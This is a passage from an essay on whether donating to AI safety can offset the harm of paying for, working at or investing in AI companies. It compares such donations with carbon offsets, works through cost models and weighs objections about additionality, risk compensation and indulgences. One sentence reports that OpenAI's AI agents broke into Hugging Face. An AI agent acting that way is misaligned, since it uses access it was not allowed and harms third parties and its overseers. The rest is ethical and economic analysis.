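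Gan applies the model to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed in September 2026. The accord commits them to safety controls and audits but doesn't limit how fast they develop AI. In the model, the accord can make AI safer but doesn't slow the race, because each company still gains as much as before from going faster. A donor who wants to offset acceleration by supporting regulation should therefore check whether the rules affect speed, safety or neither.

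Berkey's compromise would let donors fund such campaigns if they spent at least as much as removing the whole risk would cost. This works only if the risk can be removed, so people who think technical safety research is hopeless can't offset their own acceleration by paying to slow everyone else. Many of them would probably agree, and would say they support such campaigns to prevent a disaster rather than to justify contributing to it.

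A further problem is that safety donations might be such good value that the donor may already owe them. If $20 really cancelled Mina's 0.0008 expected deaths, it would save lives at $25,000 each. That is several hundred dollars per year of life, compared with about $22,000 per year of life for carbon removal at Broome's figures. Someone who believes this has a strong reason to give whether or not they subscribe. The more cost-effective the donation is, the more likely it is that Mina already owed it, and the less it can do to justify her subscription.

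Some safety donations can still count as offsets. Most people think the duty to give to charity has limits, and Mina could count whatever she gives beyond them. She can't count a monthly gift that she was making before she subscribed and would have continued anyway.

### Can anything offset the end of the world?

In 2026, people worried about AI discussed a proposal for safety staff at AI companies to pledge not to work on making AI more capable. One participant suggested that employees could instead pledge a share of their pay to safety causes, to offset their contribution to AI acceleration. Some objected that nothing can offset creating something that ends the world. Another asked what would happen if the law let people offset murder.

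The participant who suggested the pledge replied that very few people equate work on AI capabilities with murder. An employee is one of thousands and adds only a tiny amount to a danger that would exist anyway. Nobody thinks that going to work with a cough, which slightly raises the risk of a pandemic, is comparable to releasing a plague.

The reply is right that adding to a risk differs from causing the disaster, but a tiny risk to each person can add up to a large total risk. If an employee raises the chance of extinction by one in a billion, each of us can reasonably ignore it. Yet across eight billion people it amounts to eight expected deaths, while Marvin's arson killed six people. Cripps distinguishes harm to each victim from harm to everyone combined, and the employee's work looks trivial by the first measure but very grave by the second.

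An added risk of one in a billion may not be an exaggeration for someone in an important research job. In Gan's main scenario, finishing a month earlier raises the chance of catastrophe by about two percentage points. Finishing a second earlier would raise it by about eight in a billion, or roughly 60 expected deaths if the catastrophe killed everyone. The figure would still be about 40 deaths if the chance of catastrophe started at 25 percent instead of 75. In the main scenario, an employee who brought the whole industry forward by an eighth of a second would add one in a billion. The harm isn't necessarily small just because one person causes it, though anyone who thinks the scenario is far too pessimistic will get a much smaller number.

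The comparison with murder is also misleading because a safety donation can protect the same people that the employee endangers, whereas Marvin burns one family to death and protects others. John and colleagues' impossibility result doesn't cover offsets that protect the people put at risk, so a defender of AI offsets doesn't have to accept that a large enough gift could justify genocide.

Still, restoring everyone's prospects can't always justify adding a risk. Suppose the head of an AI company is about to run a system that has a one in ten chance of killing everyone. He also pays for research that lowers the danger from other companies' systems by ten percentage points. Nobody is more likely to die than if he had done neither, but hardly anyone would think it permissible for him to run the system.

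One explanation is that he owed the world the research anyway. A person who can cut the chance of extinction by ten percentage points for an affordable sum has an overwhelming duty to do it, so he can't also use it to offset the risk he adds. Mina's duty to cut the chance by one in ten trillion is much weaker. This would explain why people might be able to offset small contributions to AI risk but not large ones, without drawing an arbitrary line between them, because the duty to help gets stronger as the benefit grows.

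The objection that "nothing offsets it" could also be a practical warning about price. Offsetting a research engineer's work may be possible in principle but cost far more than anyone who talks about offsetting has in mind.

### Does funding more safety research double down?

Another objection from the same discussion concerns safety researchers who work at AI companies and donate to more safety research. They took the job because they believe this kind of research reduces the danger. If they are wrong, both the job and the donation do harm. On this view, the donation puts more resources into the same strategy instead of offsetting anything.

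Suppose a researcher thinks there is a 60 percent chance that her team's work makes AI safer and a 40 percent chance that it mainly helps the company sell stronger systems sooner. Her job needs an offset only in the second case, but a donation to a group that does similar work would probably fail in that case too. A donation to a campaign for a legal limit on the speed of AI development is more likely to help if her own work turns out to be harmful, so it is the better hedge even if she thinks research is slightly more effective on average.

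This is a good objection to some gifts. It doesn't apply to someone who sells advertising for an AI company, or to Mina, because their contribution to the danger doesn't depend on a theory about safety research. It is also weaker if the researcher gives to people who disagree with her employer's approach.

The seriousness of the objection depends on whether safety research speeds up AI, and sometimes it does. The usual example is reinforcement learning from human feedback. *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (2022) warned that attempts to make AI safer can make its dangers arrive sooner, and recommended that researchers choose work that improves safety without making systems more capable in general.

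*Why I think it’s net harmful to do technical safety research* argues that such side effects are typical of safety work inside the leading companies. Methods for inspecting and controlling AI also help engineers turn it into products, and research on dangerous abilities can give colleagues ideas for building them. Safety researchers also have to keep up with engineers who keep making the systems more complicated. These are reasons to doubt the average safety project at an AI company. They apply less to outside groups that test AI or study its failures, though companies can also use the results those groups publish.

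Defenders answer that a researcher who refuses to do work that might make AI more capable will also have to avoid most of the work that could make it safe. They add that when cautious people leave an AI company, less cautious people replace them. Both points are plausible, but they support doing safety research carefully and don't show that any particular donation reduces risk.

No one seems to have directly measured how much safety research as a whole speeds up AI. The evidence about what counts as safety progress is somewhat better. *Safetywashing* (2024) found that scores on many safety benchmarks rise along with general capability. A group that raises such a score may have achieved only what the next, more capable system would have achieved anyway. That would be a failure of additionality, like paying to protect a forest that nobody planned to cut down. The paper therefore recommended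 that people who create safety tests report how closely the results track capability.

Automating AI research may make the imbalance worse. AI systems can now do a growing share of this research, which could speed up work on both safety and capabilities, according to *Measuring AI R&D Automation*. But safety is harder to measure, so it may also be harder to automate. If so, companies could use extra computing power to advance capabilities faster than donations could advance safety.

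Even research with no technical side effects can backfire if companies respond to it by taking more risks. Economists call this risk compensation, and the standard example is that people may drive more dangerously in safer cars. *Notes on risk compensation* shows how it could happen with AI. In its model, a company chooses a level of capability C after other people have done an amount of safety work S. The chance of survival is e^(−C/S), and the company values survival at C + k, where k is how much better life without AI is than a catastrophe. The company does best by choosing C = S − k, or zero if that is negative.

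With k = 1, the results are:

| Safety work (S) | Capability the company chooses (C) | Chance of survival |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 100% |
| 2 | 1 | 61% |
| 4 | 3 | 47% |

More safety work makes survival less likely, because it leads a company that would have built nothing to build something dangerous. If k is zero, the company considers a catastrophe no worse than having no AI, and safety work leaves the chance of survival at 37 percent.

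The model is deliberately extreme in assuming that more capability is always worth having, whereas real benefits run out at some point. The post gives the example of aeroplanes. If they still crashed as often as the Wright brothers' prototypes, nobody would fly and there would be fewer crashes, but once flying was common, further safety work made each flight much safer. The post also leaves open how large the effect is for AI. Companies that are already racing may be going about as fast as they can, in which case safer methods would not speed them up much. But a donor can't assume that a safety method reduces risk by as much as it would if companies didn't speed up in response.

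### Subscribers, employees and investors

The tests affect people differently depending on how they contribute to AI.

| | Subscriber | Employee | Investor |
|---|---|---|---|
| How they speed up AI | Adds a little revenue | Does research, sales or other work | Provides money and perhaps credibility |
| Could they refrain and still give? | Yes | Partly, depending on their next salary | Perhaps not, if the profits pay for the gift |
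| Can the gift come in time? | Yes, even before they subscribe | Yes from salary, less easily from shares | Only once they can sell, unless they have other money |
| Main weakness | Nobody can measure so small a contribution | The contribution may be very large | Much of the harm may come before the gift |

Mina could easily take the option that *Can we offset immorality?* calls "Best", which is to refrain and also give. She could cancel her subscription, use a free or less advanced chatbot, and donate the $20 she saves on top of her original gift. But if the chatbot makes her much better at useful work, she has a stronger reason to keep it than Nikita has to go on holiday.

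If a popular AI company would have found the money elsewhere, investing in it adds little risk and needs little offsetting. The profits can pay for safety work, and they will be largest if AI advances quickly, which is when the work is needed most. This is a reasonable argument for investing and donating the profits, but it doesn't apply to an investor who provided money when few others would, or who persuaded cautious engineers that the company was safe to join. And if AI advances very quickly, the investor may not be able to sell the shares before the money stops being useful.

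### What if faster AI is better?

Barnett (2026), in *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating AI*, thinks acceleration does enormous good because he expects AI to bring faster medical progress, much greater prosperity and a wider variety of products to billions of people alive today. When some critics ask why he doesn't focus on the next several billion years instead, he answers that people hardly ever ask this about decisions outside AI.

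The philosopher Nick Bostrom, who helped make the dangers of advanced AI widely known, has recently argued for developing it fairly fast. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) considers only the interests of people who already exist. He compares developing AI far more intelligent than humans to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition, since all of us will die without some great advance in medicine. On many assumptions, he finds that even a high chance of catastrophe is worth accepting. He also finds that the best plan is often to develop the technology quickly and then pause briefly before using it fully.

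As a rough calculation, suppose that AI, if it went well, would prevent nearly all of the about 60 million deaths each year, or five million a month. Reaching it a month sooner would then save at most five million people, which is 0.06 percent of the world's eight billion. If we count every death equally and ignore future generations, acceleration by a month is worthwhile only if it raises the chance of extinction by less than 0.06 percentage points. In Gan's main scenario, it raises the chance of catastrophe by about two points, over thirty times that limit. Someone who thinks that a month's delay would barely improve safety could easily agree with Bostrom.

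Delay might even make things worse. Suppose, in Gan's model, that all the danger comes from AI in use rather than from training stronger systems, and that the danger is the same at every level of capability. Slower development then only exposes people for longer before they reach safety. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, similarly argue that stagnation isn't safe if the world already has dangerous technologies. Growth can produce solutions, and it makes people richer and so more willing to pay for safety. They conclude that the rate of growth that minimises risk is typically positive and may well be high. This is a good reason not to assume that slower is always safer, but it doesn't show that AI is now advancing below the safest speed.

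Others think AI is advancing much too fast. *Full speed ahead*, a reply to Bostrom, calls the case for acceleration abhorrent in present circumstances. Kahn (2026) reported in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* that OpenAI's chief scientist had warned of new dangers from faster progress, and had called for companies to slow down voluntarily and for mandatory safety rules. Bostrom notes in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* that he leaves out important considerations, including the view of someone who mainly wants to minimise the risk of extinction. Such a person would count all the future people who would never exist after an extinction, and would probably accept a long delay for a small gain in safety.

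If Barnett is right, Mina's subscription makes the world better, and a consequentialist would say she has nothing to offset. For Broome, the good she does wouldn't settle whether she acts unjustly, since a surgeon may not kill one visitor to save five patients. But acceleration differs from the surgeon's choice because most of the people it endangers also stand to gain from it. If faster AI improved everybody's prospects, it would be hard to say whom she wrongs.

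Faster AI probably doesn't improve everybody's prospects. A man of 80 with cancer may have little to lose from a gamble on AI and much to gain from an early cure, while a healthy girl of ten can wait for the cure and would lose seventy years of life if the gamble failed. Bostrom's comparison with surgery also raises the question of consent, because a surgeon normally asks the patient first, and nobody has asked the girl. Faster AI could therefore be good for people on average and still worsen her prospects, much as Greg's extractor protects one river while his motorboat endangers another. A safety donation that made AI less dangerous without delaying it would help both her and the man with cancer, so even people who favour faster AI may have a reason to pay for one.

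## How much would an AI offset cost, and could anyone check that it worked?

Someone who wants to offset a chatbot subscription needs to know how much to give and have some reason to believe the gift will work. Carbon offsets are a warning about the second need, because companies have sold them since 1989 and most of the offsets that researchers have checked did much less than the sellers promised.

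### What did carbon buyers get?

A carbon credit is a certificate for one tonne of carbon dioxide, or the equivalent in other greenhouse gases, that a project has removed from the air or kept out of it. A credit for protecting a forest lacks additionality if nobody was going to cut the forest down. If a timber company fells another forest instead, the emissions have only moved, which economists call leakage. If the forest burns down ten years later, the saving lacks permanence. Over-crediting means issuing credits for more tonnes than a project saves, whether for one of these reasons or because somebody overestimated how much carbon the trees hold.

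Probst, Toetzke and colleagues (2024), in *Systematic assessment of the achieved emission reductions of carbon crediting projects*, combined 14 studies of 2,346 projects. Each study compared the projects with some evidence of what would have happened otherwise, such as similar forests outside the scheme. The projects had received 972 million credits, about a fifth of the world's total. Some 812 million of these probably represent no real reduction, which leaves about one genuine credit in six. The results varied a lot by type of project:

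| Project | Share of credits that were real |
|---|---|
| Destroying HFC-23, a waste gas from making refrigerants | 68% |
| Preventing deforestation | 25% |
| Destroying SF6, another industrial gas | 16% |
| Supplying efficient cooking stoves | 11% |
| Wind farms in China | None detected |
| Better management of American forests | None detected |

Counting the last two as zero may be a little harsh, since failing to detect an effect doesn't prove there was none. But the 812 million is probably a minimum. Romm, Lezak and Alshamsi (2025) point out in *Are Carbon Offsets Fixable?* that it leaves out carbon that escapes later and tonnes that two parties both claim.

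In a randomised trial in India, 96 of 187 households received an efficient stove and the others kept cooking as before. The researchers found no significant difference in how much wood the two groups burned. About 40 percent of the households with a new stove also kept using their old one, and some may have cooked larger meals. Broome gives stoves like these as an example of a practical offset. If only 11 percent of the credits are real, an offset that sells for $10 a tonne costs over $90 for each tonne actually offset.

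Additionality is the hardest of these problems to study, because nobody can observe what would have happened without the money. In *Do Carbon Offsets Offset Carbon?*, Calel, Colmer and colleagues (2025) addressed this by comparing 1,346 Indian wind farms, 476 of which could sell credits under the Clean Development Mechanism, a United Nations scheme that let rich countries meet their climate targets by paying for reductions in poorer ones. They looked for credit-selling farms that were larger, windier and closer to the grid than a farm without credits in the same state and year. If the worse farm was worth building without help, the better one almost certainly was too.

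In 2011, for example, a developer completed a 91.8-megawatt wind farm at Jangi, in Gujarat, with support from the scheme. Ten miles away, another developer built a 7.5-megawatt farm without support, although the site had less wind and was three miles farther from a substation. The Jangi farm therefore didn't need the credits. Calel and colleagues found 257 farms like it, which together received 52 percent of the credits for Indian wind power, more than they would have received in a lottery. The 52 percent is also a minimum, because the method catches only the most obvious cases.

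Subsidizing a project that would have gone ahead anyway usually only wastes money, but an offset from such a project also raises emissions, because the buyer relies on it to emit more. If polluters used all the credits from these 257 farms, the world emitted about 28 million extra tonnes of carbon dioxide. The remaining farms could make up for this only if each of their credits saved 2.12 tonnes instead of one.

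Romm and colleagues blame the incentives. Every credit counts as a tonne, so buyers choose the cheapest, and they lose little if those credits turn out to be worthless. Sellers usually hire the auditors who check their own projects. Some factories produced more waste gas to earn credits for destroying it. Studies of forest projects typically put leakage above 70 percent, but California's scheme deducts 20 percent for it. Of 174 organisations that plant trees, only 18 percent mentioned checking on the trees afterwards. The review recommends concentrating on lasting carbon removal and the few other kinds of project that seem to work. According to VoxDev, a site about development economics, newer carbon markets in China and India have rules similar to the old ones.

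Nikita might respond by buying six credits for every tonne her flight emits. This would work if each credit saved a sixth of a tonne, but if nobody was ever going to cut down the forest she is protecting, buying six times as many credits achieves nothing. She would need to buy credits from several unrelated projects, or pay much more for measurable carbon removal.

### Could a safety grant pass the same checks?

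Most of these problems have a counterpart in AI safety, where donors can't start from a number of tonnes or chickens.

A safety donation may lack additionality because someone else would have paid for the same work. Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to keep AI systems under control, runs on a $36 million grant from the foundation Coefficient Giving, according to *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026). If Mina gives Redwood $20 and the foundation then cuts its next grant by $20, she has in effect given to whatever the foundation funds instead, which may have nothing to do with AI.

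Redwood was also one of two organisations that OpenAI brought in to investigate after its AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a site where people share AI models. If OpenAI would otherwise have hired a commercial firm, donors to Redwood may partly be saving OpenAI money that it could spend on building stronger systems. This would be a milder version of what happened with the waste gas, where paying to clean up a problem made causing it more profitable.

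Funders could check whether their grants were needed by using the method applied to the wind farms. If a foundation rejects a weak proposal and the researchers do the work anyway, a stronger proposal funded that year might not have needed the grant either. The comparison is less reliable than for wind farms, since researchers don't work only for profit. It would also require records of rejected applications. Manifund's *Trace*, a public database of AI safety grants, can help a donor see who already supports a group, but not what the group would have done without that support.

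*AI safety money floods into political races* (Curi, 2026) reports that some of the money now goes to politics, where the same question comes up. A donation to a candidate who wins by twenty points probably changed nothing. In a close race it might matter a great deal, but nobody can tell afterwards which donation changed the result.

Grants that pay for people can cause leakage because good safety researchers are scarce, and a group that hires one may be taking them from another group. In a discussion of ambitious safety research on *Dan Braun's Shortform* (Braun, 2026), a commenter called Buck said that mechanistic interpretability, which tries to work out how neural networks function internally, was probably bad for the safety field overall because of what the people who worked on it could have done instead. Plenty of researchers would disagree, but if he is right, the leakage exceeded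 100 percent, and a donor who paid for this work as an offset made things worse. Rules can also cause leakage if customers and engineers move to a company or country that the rules don't cover.

Permanence seems easier to achieve for AI offsets than for carbon offsets. A tonne of carbon has to stay out of the air for centuries, whereas a safety method only has to work until the danger passes, which takes 18 months in Gan's scenario. Still, a method may become obsolete before then, or a new government may repeal a law.

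The funding may not last either. In *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, Chen (2026) asks how likely the leading AI companies are to lose around 80 percent of their value within two years, since many large safety donors have much of their wealth in AI. One person passed on an estimate of 10 percent and suggested that the true chance might be higher. Another replied that a crash might matter less than it seems, because safety funding would be worth less if AI had slowed down. That is a fair point, since a crash that dried up safety donations would probably also reduce the danger, whereas a carbon project that ran out of money would still have emissions to deal with.

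Over-crediting is the most serious problem. For stoves, the certification method with the lowest risk of over-crediting measures fuel use directly with a meter. The others rely on laboratory tests or on surveys, where people tend to give the answers project staff want to hear. The evidence for safety grants is mostly comparable to surveys. A funder can count papers and ask AI companies whether they use the results, but can't directly measure how much less likely a catastrophe has become.

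Safety donors have one advantage over carbon buyers because nobody yet sells safety credits. Safety groups therefore don't have to compete to offer the cheapest unit, and most of their donors want the work to succeed for its own sake. Someone who gives only to feel better about an AI subscription has much less reason to check whether the work succeeded. If such donors became a large share of all donors, the groups would face the same pressures as sellers of carbon credits.

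### A price for a subscription

In October 2025, a donor with a subscription to Claude published a rough model of what an AI offset should cost. It avoids asking how likely a catastrophe is. Instead, it works out what share of the AI industry's spending a subscription pays for, and charges the subscriber that share of what it would cost to undo all the harm the industry does:

offset per $1 = V × R × C ÷ T

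V is how much an extra dollar of revenue adds to a company's valuation, and R is how much more the company can spend, using money from investors, for each dollar of valuation. T is what the leading AI companies spend in a year, and C is the cost of undoing the harm.

| Input | The model's estimate | Middle value |
|---|---|---|
| V | $7 for a typical startup, though investors valued Anthropic at 36 times its revenue | $7 |
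| R | 5 to 20 cents | 10 cents |
| T | $66 billion in 2026 | $66 billion |
| C | 10 to 100 times current safety spending of $30 million to $100 million a year | $1.7 billion |

The middle value for C is about $1.7 billion, or $55 million multiplied by about 31. With these values, a dollar of revenue adds $7 to the company's valuation and 70 cents to its spending. The subscriber therefore owes 0.70 × 1.7 ÷ 66, or about 1.8 cents per dollar, which is 36 cents a month for a $20 subscription. If undoing the harm costs only $300 million, the lowest figure the estimates allow, the price falls to 0.3 cents per dollar. If it costs $10 billion, the price is about 11 cents.

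The spending figure doesn't quite follow from its sources. The model takes the $63 billion that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI raised in 2025, assumes it is half of the industry's total, and spreads that total over 18 months. This comes to $84 billion a year, which would lower the price by about a fifth. The model also includes the money investors add because of a subscription, but not the subscription payment itself. If the company spent the whole subscription dollar on development, the total would be $1.70 instead of 70 cents and the price would more than double, but some of that dollar pays for running the chatbot.

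These errors are small compared with the uncertainty about C, which the donor admits having no real basis for estimating. The donor doubts that even a hundred times more research would be enough, and expects the money to work only if some of it pays for policy and advocacy, or persuades AI companies to spend more on safety themselves. So the price holds only if forestalling counts as offsetting. Someone who agrees with Barry and Cullity that it usually doesn't would need a different figure, and might not be able to offset the subscription at all.

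### Should a donor use the mean or the median?

The donor's model uses a range for each uncertain input and calculates the price for many combinations. The median price is 6 cents per dollar, but the mean is 87 cents.

The gap comes from a few very expensive combinations. Suppose there is a 90 percent chance that the offset costs 6 cents and a 10 percent chance that it costs $8.20. The median is 6 cents, but the mean is 0.9 × $0.06 + 0.1 × $8.20, or about 87 cents. The model's results form a smoother curve, but the effect is the same. If they roughly follow a lognormal distribution, which multiplying several uncertain numbers tends to produce, then 87 cents would be more than enough about seven times out of eight, but the offset could cost many dollars the other time.

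For someone who wants to leave everybody's prospects no worse, the price of an offset has to reflect the mean harm a subscription might do, not the median. Similarly, most houses don't burn down in a given year, so the median cost of fire damage is zero, but an insurer who charged nothing would go bankrupt. The mean includes the unlikely cases in which a subscription does a lot of harm, in proportion to how likely they are.

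The mean price can also mislead, because it averages the possible prices instead of comparing the average harm with the average good. Suppose we knew that each dollar spent on a subscription did one unit of harm, but a dollar of safety work was equally likely to prevent 10 units or a tenth of a unit. Offsetting a dollar of subscription would cost either 10 cents or $10, with a mean of $5.05. But a donation of 20 cents would prevent about one unit on average, so the mean price is about 25 times too high. If we were instead unsure about the harm but knew exactly what safety work achieved, the mean would be correct.

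The 87-cent figure combines both kinds of uncertainty, so a donor who only wants to break even on average owes less than that, possibly much less. But the 20-cent gift breaks even on average only because it might be extremely effective. If it isn't, it leaves the people at risk almost entirely unprotected. A donor who shares Buchak's worry about imposing risks on more cautious people has a reason to pay the full 87 cents or more.

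The donor decided to round up and give $240 a year, a dollar for each dollar spent on Claude, the same ratio Ladish chose.

Multiplying the price by six because only about one carbon credit in six was real would probably count failed spending twice. The model's price already depends on how much ordinary safety spending achieves, including the grants that fail. A donor should pay more only if they expect to choose worse than the average funder, which is possible for someone who spends ten minutes a year on the choice.

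### What happens with newer figures?

The price depends more on the ratio of industry spending to safety spending than on either total. In the 2026 discussion about a pledge for AI company staff, one participant guessed that companies and investors were spending about 1,000 times as much on making AI more capable as anyone was spending on making it safe. At that ratio, undoing the harm would cost 1 to 10 percent of the industry's spending. The price would be 0.7 to 7 cents per dollar, with a middle estimate of 2.2 cents, which is almost the same as before.

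The totals have probably changed much more. The model's low estimate for the whole safety field was $30 million a year, less than Redwood's one grant. Stan reports that Alexander Berger, Coefficient Giving's chief executive, projects that new AI fortunes will add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy across all causes if Anthropic and OpenAI both go public. If 1 percent of that went to AI safety, the field would receive $400 million a year. Anthropic has since gone public. KQED's *Anthropic’s Record IPO Raises Hopes for a Charitable Windfall* reports that the company has pledged 5 percent of its shares to charity and that its seven co-founders say they will give away 80 percent of their equity.

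The model handles this growth badly because it defines the cost of undoing the harm as a multiple of current safety spending. If safety spending rose tenfold, an offset would cost subscribers ten times as much, even though the world had become safer. It would be better to estimate the cost in dollars and revise it only when there is new information about the danger.

Fixing the cost in dollars creates a different problem when the industry grows. Each subscription then pays for a smaller share of the total, so the offset gets cheaper as companies spend more. This makes sense only if the harm stays the same however much they spend. Suppose the industry's spending rises tenfold, from $66 billion to $660 billion:

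| If the harm | Undoing all of it costs | Offset per $1 of subscription |
|---|---|---|
| Stays the same | $1.7 billion | 0.2 cents |
| Grows in proportion to spending | $17 billion | 1.8 cents |
| Grows with the square of spending | $170 billion | 36 cents |

In the last case, the model's method would give only 18 cents, because it divides total harm by total spending. That gives the harm from an average dollar, but the relevant figure for a subscriber is the harm from one more dollar. When harm grows with the square of spending, an extra dollar does twice as much harm as the average one. If each extra dollar did less harm than the one before, the method would charge too much.

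Harm could grow faster than spending, because larger budgets may let companies build dangerous systems before anyone knows how to control them. But if the same systems would arrive anyway, another billion dollars might only bring them forward by a few days. The model doesn't account for this difference because it divides a fixed amount of harm among everyone who pays.

The stock market listing also makes R less reliable. The range of 5 to 20 cents comes from startups, which regularly sell shares to pay for their growth. When a listed company's share price rises, most of the gain goes to existing shareholders. The company gets more to spend only if it issues new shares or finds it easier to borrow.

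### What would an employee owe?

The participant who proposed that AI company staff pledge part of their pay to safety causes also asked what share would make up for their work, and listed possibilities from 1 to 200 percent. People's guesses cover much of that range.

One reply put the cost of an offset at around 100 percent on average, with a lot of variation. Its reasoning was that a unit of safety work does about 20 times as much good as a unit of capabilities work does harm, but that money buys safety work very inefficiently. These numbers are consistent if a unit of safety work costs about 20 times as much as a unit of capabilities work. Elsewhere, someone guessed that one new safety researcher of median ability offsets about 100 new capabilities researchers. If both earned the same and money could easily hire more of them, 1 percent of each capabilities researcher's pay would be enough.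 Most of the difference between 1 and 100 percent therefore comes from how hard it is to turn money into good safety work.

The participant who estimated the ratio of 1,000 to 1 thought a 10 percent pledge by all employees could bring it down to about 10 to 1. That would be true if companies spent all their money on pay. If pay were a fifth of their spending and the rest went to computer chips and electricity, the pledges would come to 2 percent of spending. The ratio would then be about 50 to 1, still 20 times better than now.

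At the subscription model's middle values, undoing the harm costs 2.6 cents for each dollar the industry spends. An engineer who earns $500,000 and advances AI only as much as any other $500,000 of spending would therefore owe about $13,000 a year. With the model's lowest and highest costs, she would owe about $2,300 and $76,000, respectively. But companies expect good engineers to be worth more than they cost. If her work advances AI as much as $5 million of ordinary spending, she would owe about $130,000 in the middle case and more than her whole salary at the highest cost.

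In *Jay Bailey's Shortform*, Bailey describes a rule that doesn't depend on these estimates. While considering a job on the safety team of a leading AI company, he promised to donate everything it paid above what he could earn in a less lucrative job elsewhere. He meant this to keep money from influencing his judgement, not as an offset, but the donation would still cover most of the estimates above. Someone who could earn $200,000 elsewhere and took a job paying $500,000 would give away $300,000, or 60 percent of their pay. The rule is easy for other people to check because it requires only two salaries, but it doesn't measure whether the money does enough good.

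### Is today's price too low?

Berkey argued that people who offset their emissions should pay what removal would cost if everyone offset, since the current price is low only because so many people don't. AI safety is a more extreme case than carbon because hardly anyone offsets an AI subscription and the field is small.

Suppose that each doubling of safety spending undoes the same amount of harm, and that five doublings, from $55 million to about $1.76 billion, undo all of it. The first doubling costs $55 million and the last costs $880 million, so the last fifth of the harm is 16 times as expensive to undo as the first. Offsetting a $20 subscription would cost about 6 cents a month at the price of the first doubling and 93 cents at the price of the last.

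The model's figure of 36 cents comes from dividing the cost of all five doublings evenly among everyone who adds to the industry's spending, so it is already about six times today's price. It is still well below the 93 cents the last buyer would have to pay if everyone offset, which is what Berkey's argument seems to require.

A subscriber who rejects Berkey's argument could pay the 6 cents and say that this leaves everyone's prospects unchanged, like the dog owner who buys a cheap muzzle that works. This requires good projects that lack only money. If capable researchers are scarce instead, which is the assumption behind the guess of 100 percent of pay, the first doubling may already be expensive. If even a small part of the projected $40 billion a year reaches AI safety, other donors will soon fund the cheapest projects, so a subscriber would have to give now to get today's price.

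For Mina, the difference between 6 cents and 93 cents a month hardly matters, because she would pay $17.40 if she used the model's mean. The amount she owes depends much less on whether Berkey is right than on how much weight she gives to the small chance that her subscription costs far more to offset than it seems to.

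## Does offsetting weaken the shared effort to end the harm?

Even an offset that works perfectly might do damage if it makes a harmful practice seem acceptable. Ending such a practice usually takes laws and shared habits, and people who have paid to offset their own share of the harm may lose interest in both.

### Are offsets like indulgences?

The medieval church sold indulgences, which supposedly shortened a sinner's punishment after death. Goodin (1994), in *Selling Environmental Indulgences*, compared pollution taxes and tradable permits to indulgences. Critics have since made the same comparison with carbon offsets and, in the dispute over FarmKind's campaign, with donations meant to make up for eating meat.

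*Ethics of Tradeable Pollution Rights* (Beder, 1996) summarises an earlier version of Goodin's argument. Governments have no right to sell permission to damage a natural world that doesn't belong to them, just as the church had no right to sell God's forgiveness. Even if governments had that right, permission to pollute shouldn't go to whoever can pay the most. A charge also makes pollution look officially approved, whereas a fine marks it as wrong. And because nature can absorb a little pollution, the system lets a few people buy the right to do what would be disastrous if everyone did it.

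Simon Caney and Cameron Hepburn reply that a permit can give its holder a limited right to use nature without transferring ownership of it (reported in Heutel and Kelleher 2024, *The Ethics of Pollution Pricing*). The complaint about selling what isn't yours is weaker still against voluntary offsets. The organisation that plants Nikita's trees claims only to remove some carbon, not to give her permission to fly. A working offset also lowers the amount of greenhouse gas in the air, whereas an indulgence did nothing for anyone the sinner had hurt.

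The complaint about approval is harder to answer. The philosopher Michael Sandel developed it in a New York Times essay of 15 December 1997, which argued that buying the right to pollute is immoral. At the Kyoto climate talks, the United States had insisted that countries be allowed to meet their targets by paying for reductions elsewhere. Sandel feared that this would remove the stigma from polluting and undermine the sense of shared sacrifice that global cooperation needs. *The Morality of Trading and Purchasing Pollution Emissions Rights* (1997) promptly defended trading as a responsible way to deal with global warming.

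Sandel later compared rich countries to a hiker who throws a beer can into the Grand Canyon and pays someone to pick up litter in the Himalayas. He admits that carbon is different, since a cut in emissions has the same effect on the climate wherever it happens. But he thinks countries that pay to avoid cutting their own emissions are outsourcing an obligation, much as some Americans did when they paid to avoid military service during the Civil War.

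Spiekermann (2014), in *Buying low, flying high*, considers the comparison with military service weak. A paid substitute risks injury and death, whereas people who sell carbon reductions usually take no particular risk and often benefit. This answers the worry that buyers exploit sellers, but Sandel is more concerned about the buyers. If rich families can pay to keep their sons out of a war, they may care less about whether the country should be fighting it.

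Heutel and Kelleher suggest that if environmental policy is effective and just, people who pay the price it sets may be doing all that civic duty requires. But they are discussing taxes and permits, which governments can adjust until total pollution falls to an acceptable level. Nobody adjusts voluntary offsets this way, so Nikita and other travellers can all pay for them while total emissions keep rising.

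There is little direct evidence on whether offsets weaken people's commitment. Heutel and Kelleher describe a childcare centre where fining parents for late pickup led more of them to come late, and an experiment in which a small fine made people less self-interested. Neither study tested offsets. A donor might also treat a good deed as permission for a bad one, which psychologists call moral licensing. In *Carbon Offsetting*, Baras leaves Sandel's objections unresolved because they rely mainly on an empirical claim he can't assess.

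Evidence about how well offsets work might not end the dispute. Hyams and Fawcett (2013), in *The ethics of carbon offsetting*, conclude that people disagree partly about how much good offsets do, but more fundamentally about the right way to fulfil a duty to cut emissions. Someone who thinks each country must make its own sacrifice won't change their mind on learning that offsets work.

### Would people still pay if everyone did?

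Spiekermann's airline offered to offset his flight from London to Hamburg for £2.31, and Land Rover offered to offset the first 45,000 miles in a new car. Offsets were this cheap partly because few people bought them. In 2010, buyers offset about 131 million tonnes of carbon dioxide, less than half a percent of global emissions.

He asks whether people who offset are getting away with doing too little. Suppose you and three neighbours live around a lake and catch more fish than it can sustain. Each of you could offset your own catch by paying for a year of measures that help the fish breed. This costs £400 each if all four of you pay, but only £100 if you are the only one who does. Your neighbours refuse to pay.

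A utilitarian might say you should keep buying until you have done as much good as you can. A rule adapted from the philosopher Liam Murphy would have you sacrifice as much as you would if everyone did their part. You would then spend £400, enough for two years' worth of measures at £200 each. Spiekermann thinks £100 is enough, because you then add nothing to the harm. Berkey would presumably ask for £400.

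Spiekermann's answer depends on three features of the example: your neighbours know what they are doing, it is clear what each should do, and they still have time to repair the damage. The harm from advanced AI may be impossible to repair, because it could include extinction. Spiekermann accepts that a state may have to do more than its share if waiting for other states would risk disaster. If that is also true of individuals, Mina might have to do more than offset the risk from her own subscription.

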